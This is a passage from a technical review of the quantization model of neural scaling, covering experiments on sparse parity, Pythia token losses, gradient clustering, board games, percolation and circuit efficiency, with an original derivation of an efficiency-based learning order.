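The subtasks had frequencies proportional to k^(−1.4), which corresponds to α = 0.4. The most common made up about 35 per cent of the examples and the rarest about 1 in 17,000. The team used the Adam optimiser to train networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units for 200,000 steps, with 20,000 fresh examples per step. To study the effect of data, they also trained a sufficiently wide network repeatedly on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples and recorded its loss when test loss was lowest.

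The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, close to a power law. Larger networks and larger datasets solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The results were noisier for network size than for data. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network's random starting values may influence which subtasks it learns. In the data experiments, they kept the random seed and the network size fixed.

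The exponents matched the theory less well. The team repeated the experiment for a range of values of α and compared the measured exponents with the predictions:

| Quantity | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | α | Below α when α was small, above it when α was large |
| Training steps | α/(α+1) | Consistently higher (0.45 instead of 0.29 at α = 0.4) |
| Training examples | α/(α+1) | Much higher when α was small |

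For steps, part of the reason is that learning time grew as p^(−0.81) instead of 1/p, possibly because of the choice of optimiser. Rare subtasks were therefore learned sooner than expected, but this alone would raise the predicted exponent only to about 0.35. For data, Michaud and colleagues suspect that stopping at the lowest test loss ended training before the network had learned every subtask it could. When they also counted subtasks learned after that point, the number learned grew roughly as D^(1/(α+1)), as the theory predicts.

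Another likely cause is that there are only 500 subtasks, whereas the derivation assumes infinitely many. With α = 0.4, about 7 per cent of all uses in an infinite list would fall beyond the 500th quantum. Once a network has learned 100 quanta, those missing ones would account for about half of the remaining excess loss. Without them, the loss falls faster than the formula predicts, especially for small α. This fits the results for data and steps, but not the low parameter exponents at small α. Michaud and colleagues suggest that network size may affect both how much the network can hold and how well training works.

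None of this changes the predicted order much, since a learning time that grows as p^(−0.81) still puts common subtasks before rare ones. But it does mean that one can't reliably infer the frequency distribution from a measured loss exponent, even when the data consists of quanta by design.

### A solvable version

The original derivation assumes that learning time is proportional to 1/p. Nam and colleagues derived this from gradient descent in a simplified model of the same task. Their model already contains the correct answer function for every subtask and only has to learn how strongly to use each one. That strength is the product of two parameters, a_k and b_k. While both are small, each one's gradient is small too, because it is proportional to the other parameter. As one grows, the other grows faster, which produces a plateau followed by a sharp rise. If the starting strength is R₀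 and the correct strength is S, the strength at time T is

R_k(T) = S / [1 + (S/R₀ − 1) e^(−2η p_k S T)]

where η is the learning rate. (S here is a strength, not a number of steps.) Frequency and time appear only as the product p_k × T, so a subtask that is half as common follows the same curve at half the speed.

A real network has to discover the answer functions, so Nam and colleagues added one adjustable constant for each of time, data and size. They set these constants using a network that had only one subtask to learn, then closely predicted when a network with five subtasks would learn each one. In this version of the task, which had 32 task bits, learning a subtask took about 800 relevant examples and about 4 hidden units. In a transformer trained on the same kind of data, the time at which the k-th subtask began to emerge grew as k^(α+1), as expected if that time is proportional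 to 1/p.

The network didn't always learn the five subtasks in frequency order as it grew. In a few runs with limited width, networks used their hidden units for a rarer subtask and left out a more common one. Nam and colleagues suspect that the starting values happened to favour the rarer subtask. The networks also did worse than the model predicted on subtasks with far fewer than 800 examples, possibly because a network treats a handful of rare examples as noise in the more common subtasks. If so, competition from common skills raises the threshold for rare ones, which would make frequency order stricter than the simple model implies.

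Neither group's experiment can distinguish frequency order from complexity order, because all the subtasks are equally hard. Each subtask is to compute the parity of three bits from the same string, so each should add about the same amount to λ. Complexity order therefore doesn't predict which subtask is learned first. The results show that frequency decides the order when nothing else differs, which is consistent with most theories of learning.

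### Exponents in language models

The model makes one prediction that researchers can check without identifying any quanta. If the exponent for parameters is α, the exponent for data or steps should be α/(α+1), which is always smaller. The Pythia models had a parameter exponent of 0.083, which implies about 0.077 for training steps. Michaud and colleagues measured between 0.037 and 0.06, which is smaller, as predicted, but by more than the formula implies. They also compared exponents from earlier studies of many kinds of network and found the results too messy to support or contradict the model.

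More recent measurements are not much clearer. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) fits scaling laws to three types of language model trained on the same data: a transformer, a linear recurrent network (which carries forward a fixed-size summary of the preceding text), and a hybrid of the two. The study covers seven sizes of each type, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and five amounts of data per size.

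| Type of model | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Data exponent predicted by α/(α+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.201 |
| Hybrid | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.184 |
| Linear recurrent network | 0.183 | 0.227 | 0.155 |

The prediction is close for the transformer, but the recurrent network's data exponent is larger than its parameter exponent, which the quantization model rules out. These fits are too uncertain to distinguish the exponents of the three types statistically, so the transformer's agreement with the model and the recurrent network's disagreement are equally weak evidence.

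### Board games and unusual frequencies

Board games offer a test outside language, and their common situations tend to be hard ones. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) studied AlphaZero, a program that learns a game by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates which player will win from a given position, and the program uses those estimates to search through possible moves and choose one. They treated board positions as stand-ins for quanta.

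In the board games Connect Four and Pentago, the frequencies of positions followed a power law. Every game starts from the same position and the possibilities multiply with each move, so opening positions recur constantly and later ones are rare. The exponents were between about 0.8 and 1.0, but the formula for quanta needs an exponent of α + 1, which is above 1, because otherwise the frequencies in an infinite list can't add up to 1. Positions therefore can't correspond exactly to quanta, and the study is better evidence about learning order than about loss exponents.

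The networks predicted the outcome best from the most common positions, and their loss rose steadily as positions became rarer. This is surprising because the common positions in Connect Four are harder to solve. A conventional solver takes far longer on an opening position than on a late one, and the time it needs falls roughly exponentially with frequency rank. If the networks had done best on the positions that were easiest to solve, their loss would have fallen as positions became rarer.

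That is evidence for frequency order, but it is weaker evidence against complexity order. Solving time measures how hard it is to work out a position's value from the rules, but a network can also memorise the values of a few hundred common openings, which might not take a complex solution in the sense of λ. The comparison uses trained networks' losses on different positions, so it shows which positions they did best on, not when they learned each one. There was also no sharp boundary between positions a network had learned and those it hadn't. Neumann and Gros attribute this to positions not being independent units, which seems likely, since many positions require the same skills.

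They also changed the frequencies. AlphaZero has a temperature setting that controls how randomly it picks its moves, and lowering it concentrates play on fewer positions. Over a range of settings that left the quality of individual moves unchanged, the exponent of the frequency distribution and the exponent relating playing strength to network size changed together, but their relationship was not the straight line that the quantization model predicts. At the lowest temperatures, a small number of popular games accounted for 75 to 90 per cent of all positions, so it is hard to say how much rare positions mattered.

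Board positions in Oware and checkers have an unusual frequency distribution. Because players remove pieces, many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions, which become some of the most common. In Oware, the 100 most common positions are all openings, but from about rank 164 onwards more than 80 per cent are endings. In both games, larger networks played better up to a certain size and worse beyond it.

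The quantization model explains part of what happened in Oware. In all but the largest networks, loss rose sharply, by up to a factor of ten, at the rank where endings become predominant, even though endings are easier to solve. We would expect this if those networks had used their capacity on the more common openings. The largest networks did well on the endings too, but they did worse than small networks on the openings. That contradicts the model, in which a larger network learns more quanta and keeps the earlier ones.

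The largest Oware network had learned the openings and then lost them. Its loss on early positions fell at first but rose again towards the end of training, while its loss on endings kept falling. Neumann and Gros suggest that the network has to relearn openings because the likely winner from an opening position changes as the program improves, whereas the result of a nearly finished game hardly depends on skill. Earlier research had found that changes in training targets can leave some of a network's units permanently inactive, which would make relearning harder. A large network that already fits thousands of endings can then have a low average loss without recovering the openings. The openings matter far more for winning, because a search can find good moves near the end without much help from the network.

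This explanation remains a hypothesis, and removing all the late positions from the training data does not solve the problem. Neumann and Gros think this may be because the skills that large networks overlearn only partly correspond to late positions. If their account is right, networks learn skills in order of frequency only if the correct answers stay the same during training, which is usually the case in ordinary language-model training but not in self-play.

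## Whether skills come in discrete units

Skills can only be learned in an order if they are separate. In multitask sparse parity, the experimenters defined each subtask as a separate skill. Ordinary text has no such list of skills, and board positions turned out not to be clean units either, so the premise that skills are discrete needs its own evidence.

### Loss on single tokens

Michaud and colleagues looked for discrete units in seven Pythia models, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back. They recorded each model's loss on about 10 million tokens of held-out text and plotted the loss on each token against model size. If predicting a token depends on a single quantum, its curve should stay flat, fall at the size where the network first has room for that quantum, and then stay flat again.

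Some tokens had curves like this. On most, the loss fell at several sizes, and on some it fell gradually over the whole range. Unlike in the parity task, the losses within one model also didn't form two groups. Losses near 0 were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but there was no second peak for the unlearned cases. Most of the average loss came from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability between about 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000.

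Michaud and colleagues reply with a distinction from genetics. Cystic fibrosis is monogenic because a single gene causes it, whereas height is polygenic because many genes each contribute a little. They call a token monogenic if one quantum determines how well the network predicts it, and polygenic if several do. Suppose a sentence ends with the name of a country's capital. The network can use grammar to expect a noun, context to narrow this to a city, and geography to pick the right one. If it learns these three skills at three different sizes, its prediction of the token will improve three times. With a few dozen quanta, the improvement would look smooth.

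This may well be true, but a sum of small steps can approximate any falling curve as closely as one likes. If the number of quanta per token is unrestricted, no smooth curve can count as evidence against discreteness. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it could be more parsimonious to treat scaling as a smooth process than to suppose that most tasks are highly polygenic.

The abrupt curves are also weaker evidence for discrete skills than they look. The team had only one training run at each size, so a sudden drop between two sizes could reflect a lucky or unlucky run, and among 10 million tokens some curves will resemble a step by chance. Repeated runs would help to distinguish chance from discrete skills. The repeated run by Wang and colleagues is some evidence against chance, but it concerned training steps, not model size. Schaeffer and colleagues have argued that sudden jumps in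 ability are an artefact of all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy, but that objection is weaker for a sudden drop in loss, which also reflects partial progress.

### Clustering tokens by their gradients

The polygenic reply would be easier to test if someone could identify quanta without looking at loss curves. Michaud and colleagues tried to do this with gradients. The gradient of the loss on one token shows how each parameter should change to improve that prediction. If the network uses the same internal mechanism for two predictions, their gradients should be large for the same parameters and point in similar directions.

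Their method has four steps:

1. Take the smallest Pythia model and choose 10,000 tokens that it predicts with a loss below 0.1, which means a probability above 90 per cent. Leave out tokens that complete a three-token sequence from earlier in the same text, since the model can predict these by copying, and they are so common that they might crowd out other skills.
2. For each token, compute the gradient over the parameters in the model's attention and feed-forward layers, and rescale it to length 1.
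3. For each pair of tokens, find the angle θ between their gradients and define their similarity as 1 − θ/π. This is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 1/2 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite.
4. Feed the similarities to spectral clustering, an algorithm that divides items into a chosen number of groups so that similar items tend to end up together. For the examples they inspected, the team chose 400 groups.

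Many of the clusters made sense, but not all. In most, the model predicted the same token for the same reason each time. A few were more abstract. In one of these, the model continued numbered sequences, so the tokens were different numbers. When the team applied the method to a model trained on simple children's stories, one cluster consisted of "time" after "Once upon a", and another of nouns that the story had already mentioned.

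The cluster sizes then gave a rough test of the predicted frequencies. If each cluster is one quantum, a log-log plot of cluster size against rank should have a slope of −(α + 1), which is about −1.08 for the Pythia models. Nobody knows the right number of clusters, so the team repeated the clustering with many numbers and drew the curve that bounds all the resulting plots from above. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the slope of that curve was about −1.24.

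To gauge the error in this figure, they tested the method on cases with known answers. It gave a slope of about −1.1 for a network trained on multitask sparse parity, where the true slope was −1.4. On artificial gradients, made by adding random noise to a known set of centres, its errors were around 0.2. They concluded that the uncertainty is at least 0.2, which makes −1.24 compatible with −1.08.

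A slope between −1.04 and −1.44 is compatible with a wide range of parameter exponents, from 0.04 to 0.44. At the low end, ten times the parameters would remove 9 per cent of the excess loss, and at the high end 64 per cent. The parity control also gave a slope that was too shallow by 0.3. If the same bias affects language, the true slope is nearer −1.5 and the agreement disappears. Token frequency is another possible explanation for the result. Most clusters contain a single token, so their sizes may partly reflect how common those tokens are, and Zipf's law alone would give a slope close to −1.

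The clusters can't show that skills are discrete, because the clustering method assumes they are. Spectral clustering produces the number of groups it is set to produce, here 400, whether or not the data have natural divisions. It also puts each token in exactly one group, as if every token were monogenic. The choice of tokens also favors the theory, because the team picked tokens with very low loss partly because these seemed more likely to be monogenic. Such tokens contribute almost nothing to the average loss that the theory is meant to explain. The coherent clusters do suggest that a network handles related predictions in related ways, but that would also be true if skills were continuous.

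### Breakthroughs that the average hides

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, allow for polygenic tokens from the start. They split the loss on each token by direction of movement in parameter space. Between two saved checkpoints the parameters move a short way, and the loss on a token changes by roughly

change in loss ≈ Σ (slope of the loss along direction b) × (distance moved along b)

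where the sum runs over a set of perpendicular directions b. The full method adds a correction for curvature. Adding up the terms for one direction over the whole of training gives a curve of how much movement in that direction has helped the token. If one skill lies mainly along one direction, all the tokens that need the skill should improve along it at the same time, whatever else affects them.

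They used the directions in which the average loss curves most sharply at successive checkpoints. They then clustered the tokens separately for each direction, so a token could belong to several clusters.

They first tried this on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. This task has known skills, namely the four digit positions of the answer and carrying a 1 from the previous digit. Clustering tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well but missed carrying. In the purest cluster, only 51 per cent of the tokens involved a carry. Splitting the loss by direction raised this to 97 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for an older method that splits it by individual parameter. This is a clear success for the idea behind polygenic tokens, since the method separated two skills that affected the same token.

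They also trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster, for instance, consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The clusters' ordinary loss curves were smooth, but some of their curves along a single direction changed suddenly.

Kangaslahti and colleagues take such breakthroughs as a sign of natural categories that a model either has or lacks. The evidence that skills are separate is stronger than the evidence that they appear suddenly. In the addition task, about 36 per cent of the clusters had what the team calls a hidden breakthrough, compared with none when they used ordinary loss curves. But the team counts a breakthrough as hidden if a curve bends most after the average loss has levelled off, and even a gentle curve has a point where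 it bends most. The count therefore shows that some tokens improve late along certain directions, but the evidence that they improve suddenly is mostly how the plotted curves look.

Another difficulty is that, according to Kangaslahti and colleagues, each direction may mix several concepts, and they regard the best choice of directions as an open question. In some cases, the loss along a single direction rose for one cluster and fell for another, whereas a quantum in the original sense only ever lowers the loss.

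### Where the steps should be

The polygenic reply is much easier to test when the theory predicts the height of each step. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (published in September 2026) does this for a parity task with combined skills. It also separates two assumptions that the word "discrete" tends to combine: that a network acquires a quantum at one moment, and that each example either needs the quantum or doesn't. If both hold, the loss drops once on an example that needs one quantum and falls in several steps on an example that needs several.

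In the experiment, the answer to each of 32 tasks depends on two parities, one private to the task and one that all the tasks share. The answer is 0 if both parities are 1, and otherwise it is 1. The possible levels of loss follow from this:

1. A network that can compute neither parity can still learn that the answer is 1 three quarters of the time, which gives a loss of about 0.81 bits.
2. Once it can compute the private parity, half the examples become certain, because a parity of 0 settles the answer. The other half remain a coin toss, so the average loss is 1/2 bit.
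3. Once it can compute the shared parity as well, the loss is 0.

The task the researchers plot in detail behaved this way. Its loss plateaued near 1/2 bit when the network learned the private parity and fell sharply when it learned the shared one. Smooth learning would not explain a plateau at that level. We lack this kind of evidence for language because nobody can calculate where the loss on an English word should plateau.

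A second experiment was closer to ordinary training. The researchers trained a small transformer on 300 examples of turning digits into English number names, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". At many checkpoints, they estimated how much the next update would improve each prediction, then approximated the table of estimates with a few candidate quanta. Each candidate had a list of the predictions it improved and a curve showing when it improved them. Of the 13 candidates they ended up with, three made nearly all their improvements before the first saved checkpoint, and the rest made theirs in separate bands between about steps 250 and 1,500.

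They then built a second, sparser model from these candidates, with about 36 per cent of the transformer's parameters. It made the same top prediction as the transformer 84.7 per cent of the time. The method forces each candidate to be either relevant or irrelevant to a prediction, so it can't test the second assumption. But it doesn't constrain the timing, so the visible steps in the model's progress support the first assumption.

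Number naming and parity each have a short, exact procedure that divides naturally into parts. The researchers have not tried the method on natural language or large models, and they say that complex skills may develop gradually or combine many half-learned routines.

### Quiet features

Even when the loss falls in one sudden step, the network may have been building the skill for some time. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, including binary arithmetic and graph search. On six of them, the loss barely fell over a wide range of compute budgets and then dropped quickly.

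Naidu and colleagues tested whether the network's activity while the loss was flat already contained the intermediate results that a standard algorithm would use. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained to predict a quantity from that activity. When the task was to add two 16-bit numbers, probes could recover the carries for the early positions before the loss fell. Naidu and colleagues call these intermediate results quiet features, and found them both across models with different budgets and within single training runs.

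To check that the features matter, they removed the direction that a probe had found, then measured the loss again. In 16-bit addition, removing the carry raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. Removing another feature, the next bit of the first number, had no effect on 16-bit addition but raised the loss on 32-bit addition to 0.79.

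The networks in these addition tests had already mastered the task, as their tiny losses show. The tests therefore establish that the finished network relies on carries, but not whether it uses the carry representations it formed during the flat stretch. Probes found many quiet features harder to read after the drop than before it, and Naidu and colleagues suspect that models with the largest budgets may switch to a different representation.

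They suggest that the loss stays flat because the tasks are all-or-nothing, so a model that gets some carries right can still get the answer wrong. Here a sudden drop in loss concealed earlier progress, whereas in the models that Kangaslahti and colleagues describe, a smooth loss concealed sudden changes. The shape of a loss curve is therefore poor evidence about whether a model's knowledge is discrete.

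The definition of a skill also affects what the order of learning means. If a skill is something that lowers the loss, a network acquires addition when the loss drops, and the carries it computed earlier don't count as a skill. Probing the network's internals would put the start of learning much earlier, and could give a different order for two tasks. Some features also appeared at the same time as the features they depend on, so the internal order didn't always match the algorithm's.

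### When data contain units

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) treats discreteness as a property that data can have or lack. Its model comes from percolation theory, which studies how random links join points into clusters. Physicists use the theory, for example, to work out when a porous rock has enough connected holes for water to pass through.

Picture every possible input as a point on a grid with many dimensions. Two neighbouring points are linked if a single function gives the right answer for both. Brill assumes that the way a dataset encodes its inputs has nothing to do with the structure of the task, and therefore treats the links as random. What happens then depends on the fraction of neighbours that are linked:

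- **Below a critical fraction**, the points form separate clusters of limited size. Each cluster needs its own function, and learning that function corresponds to learning a quantum.
- **Above it**, one giant cluster contains most of the linked points. There is a single continuous function to learn, and a larger network fits it more finely without adding anything to a list.

Brill argues that useful datasets should lie near the critical fraction. Far below it, hardly anything generalises from one example to another, while learning is extremely slow far above it because the function depends on so many dimensions at once.

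At the critical fraction, cluster sizes follow a power law, so the quantization model no longer needs a separate assumption about frequencies. In six or more dimensions, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2). Brill concludes that the k-th largest cluster has a size proportional to k^(−2), which corresponds to α = 1. This step looks doubtful because it ranks a cluster by the chance that a random point belongs to a cluster at least that large. If one counts the clusters themselves, the number of size s or more falls as s^(−3/2), and the k-th largest has a size proportional to k^(−2/3). That decline is too slow for the quantization model, as it was for the board positions. The simulations don't resolve this, because growing each cluster from a starting point favours large clusters in the same way. The contrast between many clusters and one giant cluster doesn't depend on this exponent.

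Even below the critical fraction, a network can learn a unit partially. Each cluster has an internal shape with D dimensions, and if a network devotes n units of capacity to a cluster, its loss there falls in proportion to n^(−c/D), where c depends on the type of network. The best policy is to add capacity to the largest cluster until the next unit of capacity would reduce loss more on the second largest, then to divide it between those two, and so on. With α = 1 and c/D = 1, the k-th cluster gets capacity in proportion to 1/k, up to a cutoff after which clusters get none. The network starts with the common clusters, as in frequency order, but it is still refining them when it starts on the rare ones.

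How discrete this looks depends on the two exponents. If c/D is much larger than α, the network learns each cluster almost as soon as it starts on it, and the loss falls as N^(−α), where N is total capacity, as in the quantization model. If c/D is much smaller than α, the network uses most of its capacity on a few large clusters, and the loss falls as N^(−c/D). Brill takes D = 4, and c = 4 for ReLU networks, which puts them on the border between these two cases.

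The evidence so far comes from simulated data. Brill generated clusters, predicted the value at each point from its nearest known neighbour in the same cluster, and found that the loss fell in line with the formulas. Brill did not use a neural network, and gave the predictor each point's cluster, which a network would have to discover.

For language, Brill suggests that the data lie below the critical fraction, because language models handle many unrelated tasks and because a study of word meanings across languages found almost separate clusters of related concepts. The measured exponents neither confirm nor exclude this. With α = 1, the predicted exponents are 1 for capacity and 0.5 for data, while a reanalysis of a well-known set of language models gives about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. Brill offers two possible explanations for the gap. Effective capacity may grow more slowly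 than the number of parameters, which could lower the predicted exponent for parameters to about 0.39, or current models may fall short of the best possible scaling. Because these explanations could also account for other mismatches, it is hard to say what exponent would refute the model.

The same allocation of capacity complicates counting units inside a network. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, apply Brill's model to sparse autoencoders, tools that describe a network's internal activity as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. Some features may be manifolds, which vary continuously along a curve or surface. For instance, a network might represent the years of a century as points along a curve. A small autoencoder could cover that curve with one direction per decade, and a larger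 one with one per year. In one regime of the model, the autoencoder uses so many directions on a few manifolds that it finds far fewer features than it has directions.

The 400 clusters raised the same difficulty, since the researcher set the number of units. If a skill is continuous in this way, frequency may well still predict whether a network becomes accurate on recent years before distant ones. But the researcher has to decide where one skill ends and the next begins, and a different division could change the frequencies and therefore the predicted order.

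## When the two orders agree: loss reduction per unit of complexity

If a network's knowledge divides into quanta, the free energy formula can order the quanta as well as whole solutions. Learning a quantum lowers the loss and raises the complexity, so it is a small transition with its own critical sample size. This gives a third ordering, efficiency order, which ranks skills by total loss reduction per unit of complexity, pΔ/λ. Frequency order and complexity order are both special cases.

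### A threshold for each skill

The derivation below is original and not a published result. For a single skill, λ means the amount by which learning the skill raises the network's local learning coefficient. Learning skill k lowers the average loss by p_kΔ_k and raises the complexity by λ_k. With these as the loss gap and the complexity gap, the earlier condition for the posterior to switch to a more complex solution becomes

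n / log n > λ_k / (p_kΔ_k)

The right-hand side is the skill's threshold. It is the inverse of the skill's efficiency, so the most efficient skills come first. The derivation makes five assumptions, and the first is the most doubtful:

- Complexities add, so a skill has the same λ whatever else the network has learned.
- Gains add too, so a skill lowers the loss by the same amount whatever else the network has learned.
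- The network either has a skill or lacks it.
- The network is large enough for every skill.
- The learner is a Bayesian posterior, and the smaller terms of the free energy don't matter. The order therefore concerns amounts of data, not training steps.

*Bayesian Generalization Error of Poisson Mixture and Simplex Vandermonde Matrix Type Singularity* (2019) gives the exact condition for complexities to add. The loss must be a sum of terms that depend on separate sets of parameters, and the prior must treat those sets as independent. Using a skill more often only makes the loss steeper, which does not affect λ, so it makes sense to treat p and λ as separate quantities.

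The simpler orderings are special cases. If all skills have the same λ and Δ, they are learned in order of frequency. If only λ is the same, the order is by pΔ, which is the Q Sequence of Michaud and colleagues. If all skills have the same pΔ, they are learned in order of complexity, simplest first. If all skills have the same Δ and the more common ones are also simpler, all three orderings agree.

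They disagree about the invented skills A, B and C, which all have a gain per use of 1:

| Skill | Use frequency (p) | Complexity (λ) | Threshold λ/(pΔ) | Data points needed | Of which use the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.04 | 10 | 250 | 1,890 | 76 |
| A | 0.10 | 80 | 800 | 7,090 | 709 |
| C | 0.002 | 2 | 1,000 | 9,120 | 18 |

The order is B, A, C, whereas ordering by frequency gives A, B, C and ordering by complexity gives C, B, A. Skill A is 2.5 times as common as B but eight times as complex, so B comes first. A is 50 times as common as C but only 40 times as complex, so A comes before C. In general, one skill comes before another if its pΔ is larger by a greater factor than its λ is.

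This is consistent with the weaker complexity order that holds for whole solutions. The posterior moves from a network with only B to one with A and B, and then to one with all three. The skills add a total of 10, then 90, then 92 to the network's complexity, so it rises at every step even though the last skill learned is the simplest.

The last column of the table connects this result with the quantization model, in which a network learns a quantum after τ relevant examples. Here the required number is λ_k log n / Δ_k, so it is larger for complex skills and grows slowly with the size of the dataset. Using a single τ for all quanta means assuming that they all have the same ratio of complexity to gain.

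The positions of A and C are much less certain than that of B. C needs only 18 relevant examples, so its timing depends heavily on chance. In roughly one dataset in five, enough of those examples would appear early for C to come before A. The smaller terms of the free energy could also reverse A and C; a prior that favoured C by a factor of about 35 would be enough. No plausible correction would put A before B.

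### When complexity varies with frequency

Over a long list of skills, what matters is how fast complexity changes from common skills to rare ones. Suppose that p_k falls as k^(−(α+1)), as in the quantization model, that λ_k varies as k^γ, and that all gains are equal. A positive γ means that rarer skills tend to be more complex, and a negative γ that they tend to be simpler. The loss then follows in three steps:

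1. The threshold λ_k/(p_kΔ) is proportional to k^(α+1+γ). If α + 1 + γ is positive, it rises with k, so the order still follows frequency.
2. With n data points, the posterior has the first K skills, where K^(α+1+γ) is proportional to n/log n.
3. The excess loss is proportional to K^(−α), so it falls as (n/log n)^(−α/(α+1+γ)).

Apart from the logarithm, the exponent for data is therefore α/(α+1+γ). Setting γ = 0 gives α/(α+1), the exponent of the original quantization model.

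Frequency order can thus hold even if skills differ in complexity and the common ones aren't simple. With α = 0.4, it holds for any γ above −1.4. To reverse it over a list of 500 skills, the rarest skill would have to be more than 6,000 times simpler than the most common, which seems unlikely.

Real complexities would also scatter around any such trend, so a network could learn some skills out of frequency order. If complexities varied by a factor of ten at most, only skills whose frequencies were within a factor of ten of each other could change places. With α = 0.4, the network could learn the 50th most common skill before the 10th, but not the 500th. Frequency may therefore be a good guide to whether a network learns a very common skill before a very rare one, but a poor guide to the order of skills with similar frequencies.

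A similar calculation works for network size if the parameters that a skill takes up are proportional to its λ. The first K skills then need a number of parameters proportional to K^(1+γ), provided γ is above −1, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α/(1+γ)). With α = 0.4, the exponents are:

| γ | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (rarer skills are simpler) | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 0 (equal complexity) | 0.40 | 0.29 |
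| 0.5 (rarer skills are more complex) | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 1 (rarer skills are much more complex) | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Both exponents change with γ, but in every row the data exponent is x/(x+1), where x is the parameter exponent, as in the original model. Researchers who compare the two exponents in language models are testing this relation, so even a perfect match would not show that skills are equally complex.

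### Circuit efficiency

Vaintrob (2025) uses a similar ratio in *Memorization-generalization in practice* and related essays, which describe a trained network as a collection of circuits, internal mechanisms that each do part of the task. A circuit's importance is the share of cases it applies to, and its complexity is roughly the length of the program needed to write it down. Its efficiency is importance divided by complexity, which corresponds to p/λ when gains are equal.

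The essays illustrate this with French verbs. One short rule covers a whole class of regular verbs, but each irregular verb needs its own routine. A programmer with room for only one routine would write the rule. With more memory, they could lower the efficiency cutoff, the level below which a routine isn't worth including, and add irregular verbs one at a time. The ratio doesn't always favour general rules, though. Two of the most common French verbs, *être* and *avoir*, are irregular, and a table of the forms of *être* could well be more efficient than the rule for a small class of regular verbs.

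Useful efficiency also has a lower limit. A network that trains on D examples can memorise one of them, which improves its performance on 1/D of the data and adds about one unit of complexity. A circuit with an efficiency below about 1/D is therefore no better than memorising examples one by one. The free energy gives the same limit except for a factor of log n, and Vaintrob deliberately ignores logarithms. A skill passes its free-energy threshold when its efficiency exceeds (log n)/n, which is about 0.0009 for 10,000 data points, just below skill C's efficiency of 0.001.

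Elsewhere in the series, Vaintrob measures a circuit's contribution by how much it reduces the logarithm of the error. This suits circuits that supply independent evidence about the same answer, such as one that detects a cat's ears and another that detects its nose. The product pΔ works better for skills used on different examples. The two measures can rank the same circuits differently, so efficiency in these essays is not always pΔ/λ.

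Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) had earlier defined an efficient circuit as one that produces large output scores from small parameters, without reference to frequency. Their paper, *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied how a network can first memorise its training examples and much later learn a general solution, which is called grokking. A general solution works for new examples without any change, so its efficiency should not depend on the size of the dataset. Memorising gets less efficient with every example added, so there should be a critical dataset size above which the general solution is more efficient.

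As this predicts, Varma and colleagues found that a network that had already learned the general solution went back to memorising, and did badly on new examples, when they continued training it on a dataset well below the critical size. Both circuits can fit all the training examples, so they have about the same total benefit, and training favours the one with smaller parameters. In that respect the experiment resembles the special case in which pΔ is equal, although the circuits are compared by parameter size rather than by λ.

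#### Measuring efficiency with noise

Vaintrob proposes measuring efficiencies by tempering, which means adding controlled noise to a trained network. The method uses the same noisy steps that are used to estimate λ, and a temperature setting determines how far the loss may rise. As the temperature increases, the noise should disable the least efficient circuits first. A network with the three invented skills would lose C, then A, then B.

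At each temperature, the researcher estimates the learning coefficient. Vaintrob predicts that in simple networks it will mostly stay flat and jump at certain temperatures, where the noise has disabled every circuit at one level of efficiency and begins to affect the next. The length of a flat stretch would indicate how much the circuits at that level contribute. These measurements give only the circuits' efficiencies, so Vaintrob suggests repeating them at different points in training to separate importance from complexity.

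A reader of the essay objected that changing the temperature only multiplies the loss by a constant, which leaves the local learning coefficient λ unchanged. This is true of the exact λ, which is defined in the limit as the allowed increase in loss shrinks to zero, but estimates of λ use a region of noticeable size. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) decompose the statistics of text into patterns of different strengths and prove that, under certain assumptions, these estimates are insensitive to patterns below some strength. Lowering the temperature then lets the estimate pick up weaker patterns.

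The objection therefore doesn't rule the method out, but it does mean that the result describes the network only at a chosen resolution. The temperature can also be set too high. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* warns that too much noise can move the sampler into the region around a different solution, so that the estimate is no longer local. Vaintrob's evidence so far comes from toy models, such as one that learns modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division).

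A network trained on modular addition first memorises individual sums, which is simple but inefficient, and only later learns the general method, so it doesn't learn in order of efficiency. Tempering the finished network removes the memorised sums first. Vaintrob therefore expects the order within a training run to depend more on complexity than on efficiency. The circuits Varma and colleagues studied also fit this pattern, since a network learns the memorising circuit faster even when that circuit is less efficient.

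### Fitting skills into a limited network

So far the amount of data has been the limit. If data is plentiful and the network is small, choosing which skills to fit in is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. A skill's value is pΔ, and its size is the capacity it takes up. If the items are divisible, the best policy is to take them in order of value per unit of size, which is again efficiency order.

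With indivisible skills this policy can fail. Here is the best choice among A, B and C for each capacity, measured in units of λ:

| Capacity | Best set of skills | Loss reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 9 | C | 0.002 |
| 10 to 11 | B | 0.040 |
| 12 to 79 | B and C | 0.042 |
| 80 to 81 | A | 0.100 |
| 82 to 89 | A and C | 0.102 |
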